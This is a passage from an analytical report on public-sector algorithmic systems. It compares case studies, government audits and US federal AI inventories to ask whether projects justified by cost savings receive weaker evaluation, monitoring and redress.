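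Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The removal result held up when the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group. Abuse reports serve this purpose because state law requires the county to investigate all of them, whatever the tool predicts.

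Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, so the evaluation was not independent. They also found fewer wrong decisions for both Black and white children, but they judged whether a decision was wrong by whether the child was later removed from the family. If investigators and courts remove too many children from some kinds of family, a tool that predicts removals will reproduce that error and still appear accurate.

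There is some evidence that human review worked. For a time, a technical fault caused staff to see incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, as described by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. But the fault also shows that the county's checks on the software were imperfect.

Later critics found problems that the commissioned reviews had not settled. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined how technical choices in the tool acted as policy decisions. The ACLU of Florida reports that the tool could rate households with disabled residents as higher risk, and that a different design could have been less discriminatory without meaningful loss of accuracy. The auditors asked the county and the designers for comment but got no response.

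Redress was the weakest safeguard. Investigators and caseworkers don't see the score, so a parent is unlikely to learn it from them. Parents can fight a removal in court, but by then the argument is about what the investigator found, not the score that helped start the investigation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had mixed reasons for building Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, hoped it would improve efficiency and remove bias, according to the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism. According to an article in the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city wanted to improve efficiency and protect vulnerable people, not catch as many fraudsters as possible. Stopping wrong payments before they begin would presumably save money too.

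The design was cautious. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked the label it gave each application. Residents took part in the development. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner, had been advising the city informally for almost two years when the pilot approached. He told Braun, Geiger and Guo (*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, 2025) that he had nearly fallen off his chair when he heard of the plan to assess every application with an algorithm.

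Amsterdam found bias when it tested the model, and revised the model in response. It then ran a live pilot from April to July 2023, but some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The alderman in charge decided to stop the project. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, two parties asked for a technical session on the results before council members accepted the decision in April 2024.

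Amsterdam paid a team of fraud investigators and data scientists for years and got no working system. Its safety spending would look enormous as a share of lifetime cost because the city spent so little on operation, which is another defect of the measure. Still, the city used its evaluation to decide whether to continue, whereas the Australian government had already counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget before the pilot began. If Amsterdam had promised its finance department a few million euros from Smart Check, ending it would have been much harder.

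The city's caution may have had little to do with its justification for the project, though. The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the national government in 2021, and Dutch politicians didn't want to cause another scandal. A project in Amsterdam meant only to save money might well have had the same checks in those years.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. The main promise is better care, but hospitals may also hope to save money, since sepsis in Medicare patients alone costs more than $40 billion, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

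Hundreds of hospitals already had Epic's sepsis prediction model when University of Michigan researchers published a test of it on 27,697 patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured an area under the curve of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. This means that, given one randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis and one without, the model would give the higher score to the stay with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

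Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so about 70 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged roughly 23 of them.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but said it defined sepsis by billing codes, which is not the definition that matters to patients. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would therefore not have known how well the tool predicted the cases that matter to patients.

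A hospital also could not safely rely on someone else's test of the model. Outside validations of the original model produced results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Another study, described in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several health conditions, presumably the ones that most needed it.

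In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which trains on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports much better results, from 0.82 to 0.92, across four health systems and 227,091 hospital stays. But the model still performed very differently between institutions and gave many false alerts, so the study recommends that each hospital run its own test.

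The first version shows that a project can promise better quality without being checked. One explanation is that the vendor supplied the evidence, so nobody at the hospital had to show that the model caught more sepsis. In the formal model, a hospital could count nearly all the harm from missed cases (λ close to 1) and still spend too little, because it believed Epic's figures and underestimated that harm.

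### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its national exams. Ministers told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep grades comparable with earlier years. This was a service-quality justification with no obvious saving, and it addressed a real problem, because some teachers grade more generously than others.

Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For most large groups, Ofqual's algorithm did not use the predicted grades. It calculated a spread of grades for the school, mainly from the school's recent results and its current students' earlier attainment, then assigned those grades in rank order. If a school's recent students had never earned a top grade in physics, its best physics student would probably not get one either, however good they were. Small classes kept their teachers' predicted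 grades, which helped private schools.

Ofqual did a good deal of evaluation, comparing several possible models using 2019 data and looking for bias against different groups of students. But nobody had collected teachers' rankings in 2019, so Ofqual had to rank students by their actual exam marks. That made the test too easy, because teachers make mistakes when they rank students.

Redress was much worse, because students couldn't appeal directly and their schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. On 13 August students learned that the algorithm had set nearly 40% of A-level grades below their teachers' predictions. After four days of protests, the government let students have the grades their teachers had predicted.

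Officials took about four years to stop using Robodebt's method. The difference probably has more to do with who was hurt than with what either project promised. Hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Their parents were voters whom ministers did not want to anger. People with Robodebt debts got letters one at a time and often couldn't tell that the sum was wrong.

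### Richer hospitals test more

A national survey covering thousands of US hospitals is a better guide to ordinary projects than four famous ones. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest published figures on testing. In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Fewer did so for all or most of their models, and the rates varied greatly by type of hospital.

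| Share checking all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Independent hospitals usually have less money and fewer specialists than large systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in data from the previous year, testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. The University of Minnesota, whose researcher Paige Nong led that study, notes that poorer hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which may not suit their patients.

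Black Book Research, a market research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in late 2025 (Advisory Board, 2025). The median hospital allocated 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety, while large systems allocated 6.8% and small hospitals 2.3%. These figures can't be compared with safety spending as a share of an AI project's lifetime cost, because they are shares of a quality or safety budget. Four in five respondents found it hard to verify vendors' claims without formal governance.

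Wealth and skill are the strongest alternative to justification as an explanation of safety spending. About nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict risks to inpatients, which is a service-quality purpose, but the rate of accuracy testing was 35 percentage points lower at independent hospitals than at hospitals in health systems. A service-quality purpose evidently isn't enough to ensure testing when nobody on the staff knows how to test a model.

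For-profit hospitals tested the most, which is surprising if one expects the profit motive to reduce checks. This may be because they belong to a few big chains, where a central team can test a model once for many hospitals. Their three figures are also suspiciously similar, perhaps because head offices gave the same answer for every hospital they own. Only 222 for-profit hospitals took part in the survey.

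All of these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals replied. A quick test by one analyst counts the same as a year-long study. This may be why researchers who study sepsis models still say hospitals commonly adopt them without internal validation, even though four in five hospitals report testing at least some models.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found that 47% of hospitals using predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of them, while 33% did none of the checks that consistently. More than a quarter of that 33% had already adopted generative AI. Adoption of generative AI reached 77% of all hospitals in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong,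 2026). The American Hospital Association first asked about testing of generative AI in its 2025 questionnaire (AHA, 2025), but Richwine and colleagues report only on adoption.

Researchers could use the survey to test the main question of justification directly if hospitals reported on billing and clinical models separately. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of these hospitals using predictive AI for billing rose from 36% to 61%. The expected benefit of billing models is mostly financial, while sepsis models are mostly meant to improve care, and the same hospital often has both. But hospitals now report only what share of all their predictive models they have tested. Separate figures would let researchers compare the two kinds within each hospital, so the hospital's wealth and skill would be the same for both. They would still have to allow for risk, since a billing error is less dangerous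 than a missed infection.

A lack of money or skill is a good explanation for why a small rural hospital doesn't test its sepsis model, but a much weaker one for the savings-led failures. Michigan and Australia could both easily have afforded the evaluations they skipped. Ofqual had plenty of statisticians and still left students without a proper appeal.

### The cases side by side

| Project | Main justification | Evaluation | Monitoring | Redress | Outcome |
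|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny tool | Better, more consistent decisions | Ethics review and independent impact study | Staff can override scores | Courts hear removals, but parents rarely learn the score | Smaller racial gaps, disputed design |
| Smart Check | Fairness and efficiency | Bias tests, then a live pilot | Employee checked the model's labels | Ordinary objections to welfare decisions | City stopped it after the pilot |
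| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Better care | Varied by hospital, with a major outside test only after wide adoption | Varied by hospital | Ordinary complaints and lawsuits | Poor accuracy, then a new version |
| England's exam grades | Fair, comparable grades | Tests on 2019 data without teachers' rankings | Little time for any | Narrow appeals through schools | Government dropped it in four days |
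| Robodebt | Savings | Officials ignored early warnings and never evaluated the pilot | Department removed most human review | Successful appeals did not change the method | Unlawful debts and large refunds |
| MiDAS | Mixed, with savings behind the fraud findings | No sign of testing before launch | No human review of most fraud cases | Short deadlines and unanswered calls | Tens of thousands of false accusations |
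| Dutch childcare model | Mixed, with recovered money expected to cover costs | Did not stop officials using nationality as a risk factor | Staff review without explanations | Courts backed harsh recovery until 2019 | Government resigned |
| Arkansas home care | Mixed, mainly consistency | Missed errors affecting diabetes and cerebral palsy | Nurses lost the power to adjust hours | Lawsuit | Court barred the algorithm in 2018 |

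The two projects with the most convincing evaluation, Allegheny's and Amsterdam's, both aimed to improve service quality. But redress was weak for almost every project in the table, whatever the project had promised. The invented benefits agency's accuracy promise likewise required it to measure errors but not to improve appeals. If this pattern is common, comparing total safety spending would hide the difference between evaluation and redress, so researchers should compare spending on each separately.

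The table can't show how common anything is, because it covers only eight projects and we didn't choose them at random. If exactly two were well evaluated and only the top four count as service-led, both well-evaluated projects would land in the top four by chance about one time in five. We included Allegheny and Amsterdam because people had written about their careful testing, and most of the savings-led projects because they ended in court or a public inquiry. Arkansas could also move to the other group, since its officials' stated aim was consistency.

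The sepsis row has a different problem. It combines hundreds of separate decisions by hospitals, and some of those hospitals surely tested the model. The table also has no cost-saving project that was well checked, although such projects exist. Australia's manual data-matching before Robodebt was one, at least compared with Robodebt.

A proper estimate needs a fairly large random sample. If 60% of service projects and 40% of savings projects had good evaluation, a researcher would need nearly 100 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

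## What government auditors have found

Government audit offices can demand contracts, test records and emails from the agencies they examine, including agencies whose AI has never caused a scandal. Auditors in several countries have found weak testing and monitoring nearly everywhere they looked. But many of the projects had no obvious link to saving money, and auditors seldom recorded why an agency wanted a system.

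### Ontario's scoring of medical-note software

AI scribes record medical appointments and draft the notes. Ontario's Ministry of Health started and partly funded a programme to bring them to doctors and other clinicians. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved vendors that clinicians may buy from if they wish. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), vendors first declared that they met the basic requirements, then competed for up to 530 points.

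| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total (rounded) | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business items, including price, training and interface | 28 | 5% | 23 |
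| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor with zero for accuracy, bias and security could have scored 407 and been approved. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else. The average approved vendor passed by 34 points, so it would still have passed with zero for accuracy.

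Supply Ontario tested accuracy by giving every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals then checked the notes the systems produced. All 20 approved systems made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a blood test nobody had ordered or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six missed them in both.

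Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these systems make mistakes in real appointments. The test may also have made the systems look more accurate than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and sent them in. Vendors had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and choosing the best result.

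Price, training, the interface and other business items were together worth 28 points, while local presence alone was worth 159, so the price of the software doesn't explain why accuracy counted for so little. Favouring local companies is neither a cost-saving nor a service-quality reason. Like a savings target, though, the location of a company's headquarters is far easier for a purchasing agency to check than the accuracy of the company's notes.

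Price could still matter when a clinic chooses from the list. The ministry may also have hoped for savings when it started the programme, since vendors usually sell AI scribes as a way to cut doctors' paperwork. The auditors did not record the ministry's reasons.

The auditors advised Supply Ontario to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future AI purchases and to set minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but refused to change the weights, arguing that the mandatory first stage already covered all three. That stage relied on vendors' own declarations. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside security audit or certificate, and five had not supplied the required assessments of privacy and security threats.

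Minimum scores would probably do more than heavier weights. If Supply Ontario had doubled the points for accuracy and taken the extra points from local presence, the average approved vendor would still have scored about 400 and passed. If it had instead required vendors to score at least 15 of the existing 20 points for accuracy, the average approved vendor would have failed.

The software is meant to save clinicians time, but they are also supposed to catch the remaining errors. A provincial body advised doctors to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had.

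### Testing before launch

Ontario has also been preparing a facial recognition service that lets residents prove their identity online, so they can use government services without visiting an office. The aim is mainly service quality, but the testing was poor. The ministry relied on two reports from the vendor. One covered 214 people, a sample the report itself described as too small. The other covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either report and had no plan to look for bias after launch. It has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases, with more diverse testers and an in-person alternative. The auditors have not yet verified this.

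The Australian National Audit Office found similar gaps at the Australian Taxation Office in an audit published in February 2025. The tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself, and 74% of them lacked the completed ethics assessments that its own rules required. The auditors looked more closely at the 14 newest models, all of which managers had approved for use. The tax office could not show that it had checked any of them for bias during development, or that the staff who would use them had formally tested them.

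Some of this may be bad record-keeping, because auditors can only report that an agency produced no evidence of a test. The tax office admitted that it needed to manage its records better. But staff probably did not test 14 models for bias and lose the results for each one.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found the same problem on a larger scale. In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), it counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using. A more thorough audit in 2022 tested nine Dutch government algorithms, and only three met all the auditors' basic requirements.

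The results were better in the Australian state of New South Wales. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined 15 AI projects and found that 13 had been through the state's AI risk assessment. The other two had started before the assessment existed. Four of the 15 had no assessment of cyber security risks, and only four of the ten agencies involved had considered how AI should change their IT procedures, including testing. The state's rules probably explain why so many projects had the AI risk assessment, though the Australian tax office also had rules and mostly ignored them.

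Lack of time can also prevent testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress, and its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies. One was a tool that helped communities plan for natural disasters. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) thought a new contract would take too long, so they used an existing one that did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. They did this because of a deadline, but a researcher who knew only that testing was missing might wrongly blame the budget.

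Another of the 13 was a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped it in January 2023, before it went into use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Officials evaluated and stopped this service-quality project, much as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. But they kept no record of what they had learned, although the department was buying other AI for the same purpose.

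### Monitoring the system and monitoring the savings

The Australian tax office did little to check the safety of its AI models or to measure their savings. For the 14 newest models, it had no evidence that it tracked the effect on staff hours, revenue or risk, and it had set technical performance measures for only one. All 14 had been in use for less than a year, so some of this work might have come later. But an agency that neglected safety because it cared only about savings should at least have measured the savings, so the pattern looks more like a general lack of monitoring than a deliberate choice to save money on safety.

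The tax office paid more attention to a group of models used to find incorrect claims for work-related expenses. The Australian National Audit Office recorded the expected benefits of these models, so this is one of the few audited projects with a known justification. The tax office wanted more accurate risk assessments, better choices about whom to audit, and lower staff costs. It also had money to recover, because it estimated that these incorrect claims cost A$3.6 billion in 2021–22. The justification was therefore mixed, with a strong cost-saving element.

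The tax office's monitoring focused on financial results. Its main measure was the strike rate, the share of completed reviews in which staff changed at least one claim. By July 2024 this was about 98% for one model and more than 99% for another. These high rates presumably include cases where the taxpayer had lost a receipt or gave up arguing. The tax office had measured its results before it started using the models, but it left those figures out of its regular reports, so readers could not see how much the models had improved results.

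The required ethics assessment came in December 2024, more than three years after the first of these models went into use. The tax office had earlier looked at two possible biases. It concluded that the model selected more men because men claimed larger deductions. It also checked whether the model was more likely to select people who prepared their own returns than people who used an agent, but never decided whether the result was a problem.

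One part of the project was meant to shorten each review by reading taxpayers' documents. A draft evaluation from 2022 found no significant time savings, but the tax office continued the pilot. Bristol council had abandoned its benefits software after a similar disappointment, so failing to save staff time ends some projects but not others.

Revenue NSW, which collects fines in New South Wales, regularly tests one of its models. The model identifies people who may be vulnerable so that staff can keep them out of processes such as having money taken from their wages or bank accounts. Project documents gave both service-quality and cost-saving reasons for the model, including finding vulnerable people before they ask for help and spending less on refunds for orders issued by mistake.

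According to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Revenue NSW’s administration of hardship assistance*, the model's accuracy fell from 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025. Revenue NSW had set no target for accuracy, so its staff had no agreed point at which to intervene. They also did not compare the model's results with human assessments.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model identifies vulnerable people. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 people with unpaid fines are vulnerable. A model that identified nobody as vulnerable would be 90% accurate but would protect nobody. The share of vulnerable people the model misses is a more useful measure, because those people may have money taken from their wages. Revenue NSW's tests would count as safety spending, but they may have done little to protect people.

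Agencies may also measure efficiency, whatever their original aim, because the data are easier to collect. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), organised by EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices, compared 12 countries between May 2024 and December 2025. Many reported that AI had made government more productive, but they often measured efficiency more than service quality, model performance or risk, and they did not consistently build monitoring and evaluation into projects.

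If so, a project could win funding by promising better service and then report only the time it saved. The justification would predict safety spending poorly, because both kinds of project would have much the same monitoring. The European auditors did not separate projects by purpose, so their findings can't confirm this.

### Costs that agencies do not add up

Auditors have not been able to calculate safety spending as a share of a project's cost, because agencies often don't know the cost. Fewer than half of the countries in the EUROSAI audit had a clearly defined AI budget. Others included AI in wider budgets for digital services or particular departments. Most of the ten agencies in New South Wales did not track AI costs centrally or set budgets for AI.

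Officials at all five US agencies GAO interviewed found it hard to understand what AI would cost. Army staff said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model and forget the computing infrastructure needed to keep it running. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software in combat vehicles because the licences would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million in total.

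These uncertain costs are especially risky for projects that promised savings, because any overrun reduces the money left for reviewers. The Audit Office of New South Wales warns that vendors are moving from a fixed price per user to charges based on how much computing an agency uses, which can be hard to predict. An agency that pays by usage might have a comfortable budget for reviewers one year and almost nothing the next, even if no one has decided that safety matters less.

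Concern about costs can also lead to more testing. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, regularly tests leading AI models, partly to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. These tests may reveal some errors, but comparing the quality of two chatbots' answers will not necessarily show whether either chatbot treats the public fairly.

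Agencies sometimes acquire AI without making a budget case for it. The same agency bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. Such additions can bring useful features quickly, but an agency that never planned to buy AI may have no contract terms for testing it. A study that sorted projects into cost-saving and service-quality groups could not classify these additions.

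### Welfare fraud in Britain and seatbelts in New South Wales

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported in July 2023 that the department was investing about £70 million over three years in data analysis to tackle fraud and error. The department expected this to help save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31, or roughly £23 for every pound invested.

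The department had much less to report about fairness. The auditors found that it had only a limited ability to test whether its model treated groups protected by equality law unfairly, partly because many claimants had not answered the optional questions about their background. The department promised to report to Parliament each year on how its data analysis affected these groups.

According to documents that The Guardian reported in December 2024, an internal analysis from that February found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination, because a member of staff always made the final decision.

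This fits the prediction from economic theory fairly well. The department had a figure and a date for its savings before it could properly test for bias. But missing data on claimants' backgrounds would also have made that test difficult for a project meant to improve service, and the department did eventually test the model and find a problem.

Road safety, by contrast, was the main aim when Transport for NSW introduced AI to detect seatbelt offences in July 2024. The system flags roadside photographs that seem to show a driver or passenger not wearing a seatbelt properly. Researchers at Monash University estimated that it would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years.

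This project had all three parts of safety spending. At least three people review each suspected offence before anyone receives a penalty. Transport for NSW regularly audits the process and watches for trends in complaints. Drivers can ask for a review or go to court, and each penalty comes with instructions for both. The agency also involved the state's Privacy Commissioner and had the law changed before the project began. The Audit Office of New South Wales cites the project as good practice, but gives no error rate for the software.

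Both systems search a very large number of people for possible wrongdoing and leave the final decision to staff. Their purposes differ, but other differences could also explain why their safeguards do. A reviewer can tell from a photograph whether someone is wearing a seatbelt, but can't judge the honesty of a benefit claim that way. The driver can also look at the photograph, which makes a mistaken fine much easier to challenge. In addition, the seatbelt project was among the first that the state's AI Review Committee examined, which gave its managers a strong reason to be careful.

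The seatbelt project's purpose isn't entirely separate from money either, since fines bring in revenue. A budget document would be needed to tell whether the state had counted on that revenue.

### How auditors choose what to examine

Auditors don't choose projects at random, so their findings are a poor way to estimate how common a problem is. The Audit Office of New South Wales selects topics "to explore areas of risk", according to its *Audit Work Plan 2026–2029* (2026), which is a sensible use of public money. Its AI review covered the ten agencies with the most AI or the most to gain from it. The Australian National Audit Office started with the tax office because that agency relies heavily on technology. GAO's auditors deliberately chose 13 varied purchases and warn that these do not represent the rest.

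This selection could bias the results in either direction. Auditors who look for risky projects will find weak checks more often than they would in a random sample. But agencies that use a lot of AI tend to have more specialists, so a small agency with one purchased system may have even weaker checks.

Comparing justifications is also difficult because none of the tax office's 14 newest models had evidence of a bias check during development. Even if half had been justified by savings and half by better service, the two groups would have had the same result. Auditors would need to measure how much checking each project received, for example by counting the decisions that staff reviewed or the hours they spent on testing.

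Auditors would also need to record each project's main promised benefit, which should be easy because they can already demand the budget case. The Audit Office of New South Wales would have a good opportunity to do this in its planned full audit of how the state's agencies use AI. Its last sample of 15 projects was far too small to detect a moderate difference, but several audit offices could combine their results if they asked the same two questions.

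Examining a larger sample of projects closely would be expensive. The audit of the Australian tax office cost about A$893,000 and covered fewer than 20 models in depth. The auditors suggest that each agency keep a central list of its AI systems, with the purpose, cost, risks and performance of each. Researchers could then compare hundreds of projects without waiting for an audit, as long as agencies filled in the lists honestly and someone checked them.

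## What public AI inventories and impact assessments show

The US government publishes the kind of central list of AI projects that auditors in Australia asked for, and Canada publishes a questionnaire for each automated decision system. Both record an agency's reasons for a project alongside its safeguards, so they are the best public sources for testing directly whether projects meant to save money have weaker safeguards. Nobody seems to have run that test yet. The US records cover thousands of projects, but agencies had to answer the relevant questions for surprisingly few of them.

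### The benefits that US agencies claim

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, up from 710 in 2023. It leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most research. Agencies report common office tools, such as software that summarises long documents, on a separate form with no details of individual uses.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks agencies what problem each AI use should solve and what benefits they expect for their mission or the public. Das and colleagues searched for groups of keywords in 2,821 answers about benefits.

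| Claimed benefit | Examples of search terms | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | efficient, productivity, costs, workload, faster | 1,260 | 44.7% |
| Accuracy or consistency | accurate, consistent, error | 424 | 15.0% |
| Safety or security | safety, safer, security | 173 | 6.1% |
| Access to services | access to, accessible, customer service | 160 | 5.7% |
| Equity or fairness | equity, fair | 13 | 0.5% |

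One answer could count under several headings. At least 791 answers, or 28%, contained none of the terms.

The efficiency figure does not measure how many projects have a cost-saving justification, because the search counts "faster" as efficiency whether it means that veterans get decisions sooner or that a department needs fewer clerks. Das and colleagues found that when agencies mentioned the public at all, they usually presented efficiency as the way to help it.

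The word lists are also uneven. The efficiency list is long, while the fairness list has only two terms and omits "bias" and "discrimination". Some terms would match irrelevant answers. For example, "security" would match any mention of Social Security, and "access to" would match a description of a tool that gives staff access to documents. Better lists would probably narrow the gap between 1,260 and 13, but they seem very unlikely to close it.

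Some agencies reported staff shortages. One Justice Department entry reads, "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints". An office with too few people to read complaints may well have too few to check the summaries, whether or not anyone promised a saving. The inventory doesn't show whether this happens, because OMB doesn't ask agencies what they spend on testing, reviewers or appeals. In 2024 OMB did ask whether projects could get computing resources, but it dropped those questions the following year.

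### Sixteen appeal processes

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact. They reported an established appeal process for only 16 of these, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that reorganises the government's file. The site also states that on every safeguard "roughly seven in ten agencies have said nothing at all".

That claim is misleading. The figure is a share of AI uses, not agencies, and for most of the uses with no answer, agencies did not have to give one. Under OMB's guidance, the safeguard questions apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed, which excludes those in development, in a pilot or retired.

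Das and colleagues report that the question about potential impacts was left blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9% of them, so there must have been about 227 in total. The table recalculates AI Analytics' counts using that total.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 (20%) | 82 (36%) | – | 100 (44%) |
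| Impact assessment | 37 (16%) | 91 (40%) | – | 99 (44%) |
| Independent review | 37 (16%) | 90 (40%) | – | 100 (44%) |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 (18%) | 87 (38%) | – | 100 (44%) |
| Operator training | 45 (20%) | 82 (36%) | – | 100 (44%) |
| Fail-safe | 37 (16%) | 81 (36%) | 10 (4%) | 99 (44%) |
| Appeal process | 16 (7%) | 78 (34%) | 34 (15%) | 99 (44%) |
| Public consultation | 47 (21%) | 81 (36%) | – | 99 (44%) |

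These figures are based on the assumption that every answer came from a deployed use, but a few agencies may have answered for uses they had not yet deployed. AI Analytics counts 45 uses with trained operators, whereas the 18.1% that Das and colleagues report is about 41 uses.

Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blank answers about potential impacts. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the safeguard questions as new sections in the department's later inventory, so the department had apparently left all of them out of the earlier one. If so, only about 5 of the other 133 uses gave no answer on appeals, and 16 (12%) had an established appeals process.

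Twelve per cent is still low, but some of these systems may not need an appeal process. The Department of Labor's only high-impact use removes personal information from documents, so there is no decision to appeal. Some agencies answered that the law rules out an appeal. Agencies also had to submit their inventories by December 2025 but had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so they could legitimately answer "in progress".

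The comparison between safeguards is more reliable than any single count because all eight questions were required for the same uses. An appeals process was established less than half as often as any other safeguard. Redress was also weak in the individual cases, regardless of the benefits promised.

### Rules, waivers and a simpler way out

The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices. Besides testing, monitoring and appeals, agencies must complete an impact assessment, train the people who operate the system, provide human oversight, and let users and the public give feedback. An agency that can't comply must safely stop using the AI.

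Each impact assessment must state the expected benefit, the direct costs and any expected savings, and include an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepted the risk. The inventory records only whether an assessment exists. A freedom of information request for the 37 finished assessments might reveal more about justifications and safeguards than all 3,611 inventory entries, although the cost figures may not separate safety spending from other costs.

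An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices if following it would make people less safe overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Saving money is not a listed reason, but an agency with few reviewers could argue that checking every decision would stop its work. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, considers this standard more permissive than the previous administration's. The newer rules also dropped the requirement to let people opt out of AI in some decisions about their rights.

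Agencies have hardly used waivers so far. After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and described one waiver, which let the Department of Energy skip independent review of a document search tool, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

Reclassifying a system is simpler than getting a waiver. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Veterans Affairs filled in the missing answers for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. Some of these changes seem reasonable, since an office assistant is unlikely to be the main basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

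Other agencies were less prepared. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed an independent review. Justice and Homeland Security, which together have 38% of all high-impact uses, had not posted updates. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but it had a year's notice.

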